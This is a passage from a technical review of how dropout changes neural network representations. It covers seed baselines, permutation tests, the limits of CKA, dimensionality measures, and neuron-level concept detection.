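Suppose there are only three images, two of cats and one of a truck. In one network the two cats are 0.2 apart, and their distances from the truck are 0.9 and 0.8. In another network the same three distances are 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The correlation between the two lists is 0.79, so the networks share 63% of their variance.

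This method avoids matching neurons between networks. Correlation distance still depends somewhat on the axes, because it subtracts each pattern's average across neurons, and a rotation changes that average. In the earlier two-neuron example, the rotated pattern for "first only" has the same value on both neurons, so its correlation with any other pattern is undefined.

Without dropout, different seeds produced very similar first layers, but in the last convolutional layer they shared only 44% of their variance. This was about as low as for networks trained on two separate sets of images from the same classes. The result depends heavily on the choice of distance, as the figure for the same layer was 74% with Euclidean distance.

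Dropout made the networks more alike. Shared variance in the last convolutional layer peaked at 64.7% at a dropout rate of r = 0.6 and fell at higher rates. When Mehrer and colleagues also applied dropout while recording, and averaged the matrices from ten masks, the figure at r = 0.6 rose slightly to 67.8%. This layer is close to the output and has ten channels, the same as the number of classes, so we can infer little from the result about earlier layers, where most of the feature learning presumably happens.

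### Tighter clusters

Mehrer and colleagues attribute the increase to how images cluster into classes. Even without dropout, the arrangement of the classes was largely similar across seeds, with the distances between class averages sharing 88% of their variance. The networks differed mostly in how they arranged images within each class. As the dropout rate rose, images clustered more tightly around their class averages, so these differences had less influence on the matrix.

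A rough calculation shows this could be enough. Suppose the distances consist of a part shared by all networks and a random part that differs for each network. If the shared part has twice the variance of the random part, the correlation between two networks is 2/3 and they share 44% of their variance. Halving the variance of the random part raises the correlation to 4/5 and the shared variance to 64%. These are almost exactly the observed figures, although the calculation assumes no greater agreement about any individual image.

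At r = 0.8 the clusters were tighter still, but their positions matched less closely across networks, with the shared variance of the class averages falling to 74%. This would explain why overall consistency declined again.

Even at r = 0.6, about a third of the variance was not shared. Mehrer and colleagues suggest that the classification task does not sufficiently constrain how a network arranges its representations. A network has to separate cats from trucks, but it can arrange the cats relative to one another in many ways without making more mistakes. Dropout reduced the resulting differences between networks but did not eliminate them.

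### Two baselines

Dropout therefore changes the seed baseline, so a comparison between conditions needs a baseline for each. Suppose dropout at r = 0.6 did not change the networks' common geometry and only reduced each network's random departures from it. A network trained without dropout and one trained with it would then share about √(0.44 × 0.647), or 53%, of their variance. This is less than the 64.7% shared by two networks trained with dropout, so a researcher with only that baseline might wrongly conclude that dropout had changed the common geometry. A researcher with only the 44% baseline, from networks trained without dropout, would find the odd result that networks from different conditions were more alike than networks from the same condition.

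Mehrer and colleagues' results show that dropout tightens the clusters in a network's representations and makes networks trained from different random seeds more alike. Because they compared networks only with others trained at the same dropout rate, their results don't show how much dropout changes the overall geometry of the representations.

### Shuffling networks, not pairs

A permutation test can check whether the difference between two conditions is larger than random seeds alone would produce. With five networks trained without dropout and five with r = 0.5, there are 45 pairs of networks to compare, ten within each condition and 25 between them. A suitable statistic is the average difference across the between-condition pairs minus the mean of the two within-condition averages.

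This statistic uses both baselines. Suppose that the differences are squared Euclidean distances, that the two conditions have averages μ₁ and μ₂, and that their networks lie at average squared distances of s₁² and s₂² from those averages. The expected differences are

between conditions: |μ₁ − μ₂|² + s₁² + s₂²

within each condition: 2s₁² and 2s₂²

Subtracting the mean of the last two from the first leaves |μ₁ − μ₂|², the squared distance between the two averages.

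If dropout had no effect, the labels "dropout" and "no dropout" would be arbitrary. The test therefore reassigns the labels in every possible way and recalculates the statistic each time. There are 252 ways to choose five networks out of ten, but swapping the names of the two groups leaves the statistic unchanged, so only 126 splits are distinct. If the true split gives the largest value, the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008.

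| Networks per condition | Distinct splits | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 0.00001 |

With three networks per condition, the test cannot give a p-value as low as the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect. Kornblith and colleagues trained eight networks per objective but used only two per objective to compare hidden layers, so this test could not have given a p-value below 0.33 for any two objectives.

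Testing several dropout rates requires more networks per condition. If eight rates are each compared against zero, the simplest correction for multiple tests (Bonferroni's) lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/8, or 0.00625. A permutation test with five networks per condition can't produce a p-value that low, but one with six can. Twelve networks can be split into two equal groups in 462 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/462, or about 0.002.

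When there are too many splits to try them all, a random sample is enough. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that if b out of m distinct random splits give a value at least as large as the true split's, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). The extra 1 counts the true split, which is always one of the possibilities.

Shuffling whole networks is safer than shuffling pairs, even though there are more pairs, because pairs are not independent. One unusual network among ten affects nine of the 45 pairs. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, a guide to brain-imaging analysis, recommends reassigning whole people for the same reason, since shuffling pairs of people produces too many false positives. With three networks per condition, there are 15 pairs, nine of them between conditions, and 5,005 ways to choose which nine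 carry that label. Shuffling pairs could therefore give a p-value of 0.0002, when the smallest p-value possible from reassigning whole networks is 0.1.

The test also has to account for any pairing in the design. If each network with dropout starts from the same weights as one without it, the test should swap labels only within these pairs. Five pairs give 16 distinct splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, and at least six pairs are needed to get below 0.05.

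A small p-value shows that the two groups of networks are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show why. Roy, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DTH* that a widely used permutation test on distances responds both to a shift between groups and to a change in their spread. Since dropout can change the spread between seeds, spread needs its own test. Reshuffling the labels doesn't work for this test, because if the conditions lie far apart, most shuffled groups contain networks from both and look widely spread. Roy and colleagues instead use a permutation scheme that allows for the shift, and they compare the whole distribution of distances within each group, because two groups can have the same average spread but differ in other ways.

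### Steps, loss or accuracy

When comparing networks trained with and without dropout, a researcher usually can't match them on training steps, training loss and test accuracy all at once.

Mehrer and colleagues trained all their networks for the same number of epochs, but dropout can slow training. *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks* (2020) attributes this to the extra variance from the masks. It cites a result for tree-shaped linear networks in which the convergence rate is multiplied by (1 − r)ᴸ, where r is the dropout rate and L is the number of layers. With r = 0.5 and four layers, this divides the rate by 16. After the same number of steps, a dropout network may therefore just be at an earlier stage of training than a network without dropout.

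This is a serious concern for the consistency result, because in networks without dropout, shared variance was high after the first epoch and fell as accuracy rose. Dropout could therefore make networks more alike simply by slowing their training. Slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the networks without dropout had fairly stable representations from about epoch 50, long before training ended. Moderate dropout also increased test accuracy, whereas networks at an earlier stage of training are usually less accurate.

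Matching training loss, as Pona did in the toy models, removes this problem but creates another. The researcher should calculate both losses with dropout off, since the loss during training includes the dropout penalty. Even then, a dropout network usually fits its training data less closely, so the plain network has to stop training early to match it. Early stopping also limits overfitting, so the experiment compares dropout with another regulariser.

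Matching test accuracy ensures that neither condition is better at the task. But if dropout changes features by preventing overfitting, matching also removes part of the effect under study. Picking individual seeds with similar scores doesn't help much. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), some networks trained with different seeds differed by more than one percentage point on the test set, but the higher-scoring ones were no more accurate on other unseen data from the same distribution. Matching the average accuracy of each condition is better.

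Networks with equal accuracy can also retain differences from earlier in training. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of networks with different training histories after the same further training. Sixteen pairs reached matching accuracy within 10,000 updates, but on average the networks in these pairs still disagreed on 3% of predictions, and their hidden representations remained clearly different. An early slowdown from dropout might therefore cause differences between the plain and dropout networks that remain after they reach the same accuracy.

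Kornblith and colleagues instead chose the best stopping point for each objective, 146 epochs without dropout and 172 with it. Dropout raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%, and class separation, a measure of how tightly images cluster by class, from 0.349 to 0.461. This agrees with the tighter clusters that Mehrer and colleagues found. The size of the gap depends on when training stops, because separation in the plain networks peaked early and then fell, but the conclusion held at other epochs. Kornblith and colleagues also trained networks on altered copies of the images (data augmentation), which improved accuracy with little change in class separation, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the tighter clusters.

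The safest approach is to save each network at many points during training and plot the measure of interest against steps, loss and accuracy. If the conditions differ on all three plots, the difference is unlikely to result from the choice of which quantity to match the networks on.

### Common faults

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| One network per condition | A second seed differs from the first as much as the two conditions differ |
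| Unmatched accuracy | The difference disappears at equal accuracy, or other ways of raising accuracy also produce it |
| Slower training | The dropout network resembles an earlier stage of the plain network, and the difference shrinks with more training |
| Dead units | Some units are zero for every input |
| Another setting changed too | The difference remains when only dropout is removed |

Dead units can distort distances as well as measures of sparsity. The activation patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation of −1, so their correlation distance is 2. Adding two dead units turns them into (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The layer carries the same information and the Euclidean distance between the patterns is unchanged, but their correlation distance falls to 1.33.

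Weight decay and batch normalisation are the settings most likely to cause confusion, because the same amount of weight decay can have quite different effects in networks with and without batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's total input to a standard mean and variance across a batch of examples. If weight decay halves the unit's incoming weights, the rescaling cancels the change. Kornblith and colleagues note that extra weight decay then has no explicit regularising effect, unless training also penalises the scale parameters of the batch normalisation, but it still affects the course of training.

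Dropout interacts with batch normalisation too. At r = 0.5, dropout doubles the average squared value of each activation during training. A batch normalisation layer placed after it stores a variance that includes this noise and still uses it at test time. Dropout is then off, so the layer shrinks its inputs too much, which can look like a change in the representation. Re-estimating the stored values with dropout off, before recording anything, avoids this.

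## Comparing the geometry of whole layers

Mehrer and colleagues compared networks by the distances between images in each one. Most researchers use a closely related method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) brought to the study of neural networks. Others summarise a layer by the number of dimensions its activity fills. Either approach can reveal a change in geometry, but neither is meant to detect how features line up with neurons. CKA can also miss the loss of a feature.

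### Centred kernel alignment

The usual version, linear CKA, takes three steps:

1. Run both networks on the same inputs, record one layer's activations in each, and subtract every neuron's average.
2. In each network, take the dot product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs. This gives a table K for the first network and a table L for the second.
3. Multiply the matching entries, add up the products and normalise:

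CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 when the two tables are proportional. Rotating a layer leaves every dot product unchanged, so CKA between a layer and a rotated copy of it is always 1. Multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change CKA either, but stretching some directions more than others does. The 2019 paper argues that a similarity measure should detect this uneven stretching, because a measure that ignored every invertible linear transformation could not tell apart layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

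To test CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks from different starting weights and tried to find each layer's counterpart in the other networks by picking the most similar layer. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for older measures based on canonical correlation. They assumed that networks with different starting weights learn similar layers. The test shows that CKA can locate a layer, which is much easier than detecting how a regulariser changed it.

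CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. If two layers carry the same independent features along perpendicular directions, with variances λᵢ in one and μᵢ in the other, the formula reduces to

CKA = Σᵢ λᵢμᵢ / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σᵢ μᵢ²)

With two features, this gives:

| Variances in layer A | Variances in layer B | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, rotated by 45 degrees | 1 |
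| 3, 1 | 2, 0 | 0.95 |
| 100, 1 | 1, 100 | 0.02 |

The second row is the earlier linear example, in which dropout at r = 0.5 removes the weaker feature from a layer of two units. CKA is still 0.95, even though half of the features are gone. In the third row, a linear readout could recover both features perfectly from either layer, yet CKA is almost zero. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that pairs of layers can predict each other perfectly while their CKA tends to zero.

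### Where CKA goes wrong

CKA is also insensitive to weak directions in trained networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal directions from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the weakest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two networks trained with different random seeds. CKA reached that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicted a sentence's sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

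CKA is very sensitive to the loss of the strongest direction. In an artificial example from *Geometric Stability* (2026), deleting only that direction lowered CKA to 0.27.

A few unusual inputs can have the same effect. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated CKA between two layers that are identical except that one input, or one group of inputs, has been moved far away. With 1,000 images and 16 equally strong directions, moving a single typical image far enough lowers CKA to about 0.004. This move has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to it. Moving a whole class away from the others can also lower CKA, even though the same linear classifier still separates the classes with the same margin. Davari and colleagues also adjusted networks to make CKA high or low at will, with little change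 in the networks' outputs.

These failures matter here because dropout should remove weak features first, and CKA is least likely to detect that change. Dropout also makes the representations of examples in the same class more similar, which may change the CKA score a lot even if the network still represents the same properties.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance, a useful second measure, rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and reports the distance that remains. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) reports that CKA's response to a change in one direction grows with the square of that direction's variance, while the response of a score closely related to Procrustes grows in proportion to the variance. For the two layers with variances (3, 1) and (2, 0), that score is 0.87, compared with 0.95 for CKA. In the BERT test, Procrustes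 detected the damage after about 85% of the directions had been removed, when the classifier's accuracy was 70%. This is earlier than CKA but still late, and Procrustes doesn't detect rotation either.

### Late layers and transfer to other tasks

The earlier finding that nine training objectives differed only in the last third of the network relied on CKA. Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier built from 16 convolutional blocks, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The differences began around block 13. Dropout acted only on the penultimate layer, so it could have affected these blocks only through the corrections that training passes backwards.

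The similarity of the earlier blocks rules out large changes in their directions of highest variance, but a feature with little variance could appear or disappear without much effect on CKA. The share of active units in the first three of the network's four stages was also broadly similar under all objectives, which is consistent with the CKA result.

Kornblith and colleagues then tested whether the features were useful for other tasks. They froze each network, trained a linear classifier on its penultimate-layer activations, and repeated this for eight other image collections. Dropout improved accuracy on ImageNet but reduced it on seven of the eight. Extra weight decay on the final layer had the same kind of effect, and usually a larger one:

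| Training | Class separation | Car models | CIFAR-100 | Pet breeds | Average after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.349 | 60.3% | 76.9% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 54.7% | 75.0% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| Extra weight decay | 0.572 | 50.3% | 73.7% | 92.4% | 86.4% |

Their explanation is that both regularisers squeeze together the images within each class. This helps separate ImageNet's classes but discards variation that another task may need, such as the differences between car models that share an ImageNet label. The exception, pet breeds, fits this explanation because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

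The best support comes from a different training objective, whose "temperature" setting directly controls class separation. Two settings gave the same ImageNet accuracy, 77.6%, but class separations of 0.562 and 0.770. A linear classifier using the last hidden layer identified car models with 45.1% accuracy at the lower separation and 25.7% at the higher one. So networks that perform equally well on their own task can differ greatly in how useful their last hidden layer is to a linear classifier on another task. Dropout itself reduced transfer accuracy much less, and a linear classifier's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing from the layer.

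When training on the new task could change all the weights (last column of the table), the differences in accuracy between the three networks almost disappeared. One would expect this if the regularisers mainly affected late layers, since fine-tuning changes those layers substantially anyway.

### Two measures of dimensionality

Unlike CKA, which compares two layers, dimensionality describes a single layer. Both common measures of dimensionality start from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the layer's activations. These eigenvalues, written λ₁, λ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, are the variances along the layer's principal directions.

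The participation ratio is

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

If four directions have eigenvalues 4, 4, 4 and 4, the ratio is 16²/64 = 4. If the eigenvalues are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total variance is still 16, but the ratio is 16²/172, or about 1.5. The activity still varies in four directions, but one of them accounts for most of the variance.

The decay exponent α describes how quickly the eigenvalues fall when λᵢ is roughly proportional to 1/iᵅ. A plot of log λᵢ against log i is then roughly a straight line with a slope of −α. A larger α means fewer effective dimensions. For a layer with 250 directions that follows this rule exactly, the participation ratio is about 149 at α = 0.5, 23 at α = 1 and 5 at α = 1.5.

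Rotating a layer changes neither measure, because the variances along its principal directions stay the same. The eigenvalues also don't show what those directions represent, so two layers with no features in common can have identical spectra.

Low dimensionality can also have more than one cause. A layer of 16 neurons with 16 independent features of equal variance has a participation ratio of 16. The ratio falls to 4 if the layer keeps only four features, whether each is on one neuron or copied across four. Dropout might do either, since it removes weak features and encourages copying. Removing a neuron distinguishes the two cases, because losing one active neuron erases a feature in the first case but not in the second.

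### Ten AlexNets

Prince, Fajardo and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Dropout Reveals an Optimal Balance of Efficiency and Robustness*, measured dimensionality and removed neurons. They trained AlexNets on ImageNet for 100 epochs at each of ten dropout rates, from r = 0 to r = 0.9. They applied dropout to the first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, and used no weight decay. Like the 2023 manuscript it replaces, the paper appears to use only one network per rate.

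The networks' top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right label was among the five best guesses, varied by at most 10 percentage points and was highest at r = 0.5. That difference is small for such a wide range of rates, though not negligible.

Prince and colleagues measured dimensionality by recording fc6 on 1,000 validation images with dropout off and fitting the decay exponent to the first 250 eigenvalues. The eigenvalues decayed faster as r rose, so the layer's effective dimensionality fell steadily. Using a different set of 515 images changed the exponents by only 0.02 on average.

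Random seeds are unlikely to explain a steady trend across ten networks. If seeds alone determined the exponents, the chance of all ten falling in perfect order would be 1 in 3.6 million, and even a nearly perfect order would be very unlikely.

The interpretation is less certain, because Prince and colleagues standardised the activations first. If they standardised each neuron separately, as is usual, this makes the participation ratio depend on rotation. Suppose that two independent features have variances of 4 and 1. With one feature per neuron, standardising gives both neurons a variance of 1, and the participation ratio is 2. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the two neurons have a correlation of 0.6, and the ratio after standardising is only 1.5. Dropout could therefore appear to lower dimensionality just by mixing features across neurons. Repeating the analysis on activations that are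 centred but not standardised would show whether it did.

Activity in fc6 also became less sparse as r rose, with each image activating more units and each unit responding to more images. Srivastava and colleagues saw the opposite in their autoencoder. The fc6 result also differs from the ResNet-50 study, in which the plain network had the least sparse penultimate layer, with 92.8% of activations above zero. So dropout doesn't have one general effect on sparsity. In fc6, more active units and fewer dimensions suggest that dropout spread features over more neurons.

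Prince and colleagues calculated a table of distances between 250 images for every layer of every network, then compared all the tables. The networks differed most in the fully connected layers, where dropout was applied, but their convolutional layers differed too. Because there was only one network per dropout rate, some of this difference must be ordinary variation between seeds, which Mehrer and colleagues found to be large in late convolutional layers. The first pooling layer, near the input, hardly changed. This fits the ResNet-50 result, where differences also extended back from the output but not as far as the early layers.

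### Lesions and the match to the brain

In the lesion experiment, Prince and colleagues set randomly chosen fc6 units to zero in each trained network and measured how much of its original accuracy it kept. They removed up to 95% of the units, with ten random selections for each lesion size. The network trained without dropout got steadily worse as lesions grew. Up to a dropout rate of r = 0.7, networks trained with more dropout could lose more units with little effect. Above that rate, large lesions did more damage again.

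The improvement up to a dropout rate of 0.7 is good evidence of redundancy, which the participation ratio alone can't provide. It is also expected, because training at those rates directly favours it. However, the lesions weren't quite the same as training masks, because the paper describes no rescaling of the surviving units. Removing 80% of fc6 therefore cuts the average signal to the next layer to a fifth and makes it noisier. Running the lesions with and without rescaling would show how much of the damage comes from the weaker signal and how much from the noise.

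The decline beyond 0.7 is less certain. When Prince and colleagues lesioned fc7 instead, resistance kept rising with the dropout rate.

They also compared the networks with brain scans of eight people who had each viewed the same 515 photographs three times. They measured the distances between photographs in fc6 activity and in activity from the part of the visual cortex that responds to objects, then correlated the two sets of distances. The network with r = 0.7 matched the brain best, and its decay exponent was also the closest to the human average of 1.13.

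Prince and colleagues suggest that r = 0.7 balances efficient, high-dimensional codes with robust, low-dimensional ones, but the evidence comes from only one network with that value. The error bars for the lesions reflect different selections of units, and the spread in the brain comparison reflects different people, so neither shows how much a second network with r = 0.7 would differ from the first. The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all describe the same layer of the same ten networks.

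The results for fc7 weaken the link further. The network with r = 0.7 again matched the brain best, but the one with r = 0.3 had the exponent closest to the human value. The paper's appendix concludes that the exponent is not enough to predict a match with the brain, and that the exponent, lesion resistance and brain match don't always go together.

### Dropout throughout an autoencoder

Marshall and Kirchner applied dropout to all layers of an autoencoder whose encoder was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet classification. They trained the whole autoencoder on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. Because the encoder was pretrained, the experiment shows how dropout changes existing features at least as much as it shows which features a network learns from scratch.

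Dropout made the eigenvalues fall faster in both Marshall and Kirchner's study and Prince and colleagues' study. Marshall and Kirchner report that more dropout generally gives a lower exponent, whereas Prince and colleagues report a higher one, because the two papers use opposite signs. Marshall and Kirchner report the slope of the line on a log-log plot, so a spectrum that falls as 1/i has an exponent of −1 and a steeper one has, say, −1.5. For Prince and colleagues, the same spectra have exponents of 1 and 1.5. (Their printed equation would give negative values, but their regression uses −log i, which reverses the sign.)

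The sizes of the exponents are harder to compare because Marshall and Kirchner fitted only the 10th to the 50th eigenvalues, while Prince and colleagues fitted the first 250 and gave the leading ones more weight. A regulariser that strengthened only the top few directions would change Prince and colleagues' fit but hardly affect Marshall and Kirchner's.

The fitted line also described many layers poorly. Early layers followed a power law well, but later ones had step-like spectra, especially at higher dropout rates, with a run of fairly similar eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop. Marshall and Kirchner interpret the step as a sign of error correction, in which the layer uses a limited set of directions and leaves the others nearly empty so that it can repair damage. The drop was less sharp than a linear error-correcting code would produce, so they suspect that the learned code is partly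 nonlinear.

When the eigenvalue spectrum has a sharp drop, the fitted exponent depends mostly on where the drop falls. If 60 directions are equally strong and the rest are almost empty, a fit from the 10th to the 50th eigenvalue gives an exponent of zero, as if the layer used every direction equally. If only 30 are equally strong, the same fit crosses the drop and gives a steep slope. The participation ratio would be close to 60 in the first case and 30 in the second, which describes the difference much better, though plotting the whole spectrum is better still.

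Marshall and Kirchner also projected the activations onto random directions. These projections explained more of the variance in the input at higher dropout rates and in deeper layers. Marshall and Kirchner take this to mean that dropout makes some global properties of the input easier to read. They may be right, but the result isn't independent of the faster decay, because when a few directions hold most of the variance, a random projection mostly picks up those directions.

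### Geometry in the weights

Lässig used much smaller networks, with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and ten outputs, and trained them on MNIST for only two epochs. Lässig also measured weights instead of activations, calculating the cosine of the angle between the incoming weight vectors of each pair of output neurons. The resulting table is similar to the one in CKA, but with neurons in place of images, and it would stay the same if the last hidden layer and the weights were rotated together.

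This measures representational ambiguity, the study's term for how uncertain one remains about what a neuron represents after seeing how it relates to the others. The identification rates given earlier, 100% with dropout and 38% without it, come from matching these tables, where guessing would give 10%.

The gap probably exaggerates the difference in geometry. The method tries all 3.6 million orderings of the ten neurons and picks the one that best fits a reference table. In the plain networks, the correct ordering was often close to the best fit but not clearly better than the alternatives, so a small difference between seeds could change which ordering was picked. With dropout, the correct ordering fit much better than the alternatives. A second method, which trained another network to name the digit from the table, was less accurate in both cases, at 75% with dropout and 25% without, but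 the gap was still threefold.

The geometry of the output weights also carried over between architectures. Reference tables from networks with two hidden layers of 25 units, or one of 100, worked well for the original networks. Dropout also made it easier to tell from the table whether a network had trained on digits or pictures of clothing, raising accuracy from 84.3% to 99.8%.

Lässig leaves open why the order was reversed for the input neurons. Dropout may have slowed learning in the first layer, which would matter a good deal after only two epochs. Longer training would test this and show whether the consistent output geometry lasts or is partly a feature of early training.

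## Comparing individual neurons

CKA ignores rotation, so it can't show whether a regulariser has lined features up with neurons. That requires examining neurons individually. In the original dropout papers, researchers did this by looking at pictures of filters. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead counted how many different visual concepts had a neuron that detected them.

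### Counting concept detectors

The method needs images in which the concepts are already labelled. Bau's team combined several collections into one, called Broden, with labels for about 1,200 colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark exact pixels, but texture and scene labels cover whole images. A unit in a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so it produces a map of activations for each image. The procedure for each unit is:

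1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at every location.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labels, and mark the area where it exceeds the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either, summed over the images. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
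5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

The layer's score is the number of distinct concepts that have at least one detector. Ten dog detectors therefore count once.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a concept covers as much area as the unit's marks do, an overlap of only 7.7% reaches it. That is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance, but more than 90% of the unit's strongest activity can still fall on something else, so a "detector" in this sense can easily be polysemantic. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

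### Rotating a trained layer

Bau and colleagues then repeated the two-neuron rotation on a real layer. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205 (2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene). The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors, and smaller rotations reduced the number less. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's outputs need not change.

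The longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also tests whether a network can be trained on top of a rotated layer. With the layers up to conv5 frozen, new later layers reached 51.9% accuracy when trained on the original conv5 output and 51.7% when trained on the rotated output. Ten more rotations of two other AlexNets also reduced the number of detectors.

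In these networks, single neurons match human concepts much better than random directions do, but this can't be detected from accuracy. The rotation test could also isolate dropout's effect on how features align with neurons. Rotating a layer preserves its information, so any detectors that rotation destroys depended on alignment. If dropout aligns features with neurons, rotation should destroy more detectors in a network trained with dropout than in one trained without it. Bau's team did not run that comparison.

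### AlexNet without dropout

One study counted detectors in an AlexNet trained without dropout. The baseline used dropout in its fully connected layers, and three repeats differed from it only in their random starting weights. Of two other variants, one removed the dropout and the other added batch normalisation to every convolutional layer.

| Network | Accuracy on Places205 | Detectors in conv5 |
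|---|---|---|
| With dropout, three repeats | about 50.0% | Similar numbers in all repeats |
| Without dropout | 49.2% | More texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| With batch normalisation | 50.5% | Far fewer detectors |

The dropout result is weak evidence that dropout changes features, though it is often cited for this. There appears to be only one network without dropout. Comparing it with the baseline and the three repeats gives five networks, any of which could be the odd one out, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.2. In the text, Bau and colleagues say that the repeats have similar total numbers of detectors, but not that they have a similar split between textures and objects, which is where the effect appears.

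As in the ResNet-50 experiment, the dropout was in layers after conv5, the layer measured, so it could affect conv5 only indirectly. The experiment therefore shows little about how dropout affects the layer it is applied to.

The automatic labels also seem less reliable for textures than for objects. Human raters looked at the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of an AlexNet trained on Places205, and judged whether the automatic label fitted. In conv5 they accepted 75% of the labels for object units but only 39% for texture units. They accepted 96% of the texture labels that people had written, so the textures were not hard to recognise. In one case, the method chose the texture label "chequered" for a unit that raters saw as a window detector. A few more mistakes of this kind in the network without dropout would make it appear to have more texture detectors and fewer object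 detectors than it really has.

The batch normalisation result also comes from a single network, but the effect was larger. The network with batch normalisation was slightly more accurate, so worse performance can't explain the effect. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations and lets training rotate the axes freely. This explanation needs more support, because batch normalisation does not itself mix units.

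### Scoring neurons without a list of concepts

Network Dissection can't credit a neuron with a concept that Broden lacks. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, avoid a fixed list by using a second, larger image model as the judge. To score a neuron, they collect the 50 test images that activate it most, crop each to the part that matters to the neuron, and let the judge turn each crop into a vector. Crops with similar content get similar vectors. Three scores follow:

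- Clarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of the neuron's 50 vectors. It is high if all the crops show much the same thing.
- Polysemanticity splits the 50 vectors into two clusters, adds up each cluster, and takes one minus the cosine similarity of the two sums.
- Redundancy averages the 50 vectors into one vector per neuron, finds each neuron's most similar neighbour in the layer, and averages those similarities.

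In user studies, the first two scores and the similarity measure behind the third had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements.

Dreyer and colleagues trained four architectures for 100 epochs on a small subset of ImageNet, with and without dropout (r = 0.4), and scored the penultimate layer. They ran each setting eight times. The paper gives the number of classes as both 26 and 23, but lists 37.

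| Network | Clarity, without → with dropout | Polysemanticity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.0 → 44.0 | 91.9 → 92.3 | 84.3 → 83.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.1 → 47.9 | 89.6 → 89.9 | 88.9 → 89.6 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 → 47.1 | 83.3 → 83.7 | 81.6 → 85.1 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.5 → 39.6 | 84.7 → 78.4 | 79.1 → 81.6 |

The changes in the ResNets are probably noise. The paper lists the networks without dropout a second time, as the baseline for another experiment, and those scores differ from the first set by up to 0.6 points. The ResNets' scores changed by at most one point, and in opposite directions for clarity and redundancy. The VGG networks' scores changed by several points, and clarity and redundancy rose in both versions. Polysemanticity fell only in the version with batch normalisation.

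It is unclear why the ResNets hardly reacted. The training description doesn't specify which layers had dropout, so its location could differ between architectures.

The table also supports the earlier result on batch normalisation. Batch normalisation lowered the clarity of VGG-13 by 6.3 points without dropout and 7.5 points with dropout, and both decreases were larger than the increase from dropout.

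The redundancy score does not show that dropout made copies of features. Dreyer and colleagues point out that two neurons can have similar images but respond to different things in them, such as the stripes of a zebra and those of a striped fish. This experiment has a further problem, because the VGG layer has over 500 neurons and the task has at most 37 classes. If dropout made every neuron specific to one class, each class would have more than a dozen neurons with similar top images, even if each detected a different part of the animal. Greater class-specificity would therefore raise both clarity and redundancy.

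Some neurons were more class-specific in the dropout network. One neuron in the plain VGG-13 responded to flamingo feathers and to sunsets, and its closest counterpart in the dropout network responded only to the feathers. This fits the tighter class clusters that Mehrer and colleagues found. But the researchers do not show the closest counterparts in a second plain network, which might also have separated the feathers from the sunsets.

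Dropout also had a milder effect than an L1 penalty on the layer's activations. At its strongest setting, the penalty raised the clarity of the plain VGG-13 from 41.8 to 52.1 and cut its redundancy from 81.6 to 52.9.

### Two MNIST studies that seem to disagree

Two other studies measured how neurons share information, but not what individual neurons detect. Their results appear to conflict. One found that dropout makes a representation "less distributed", and the other found that it spreads the same information over more neurons.

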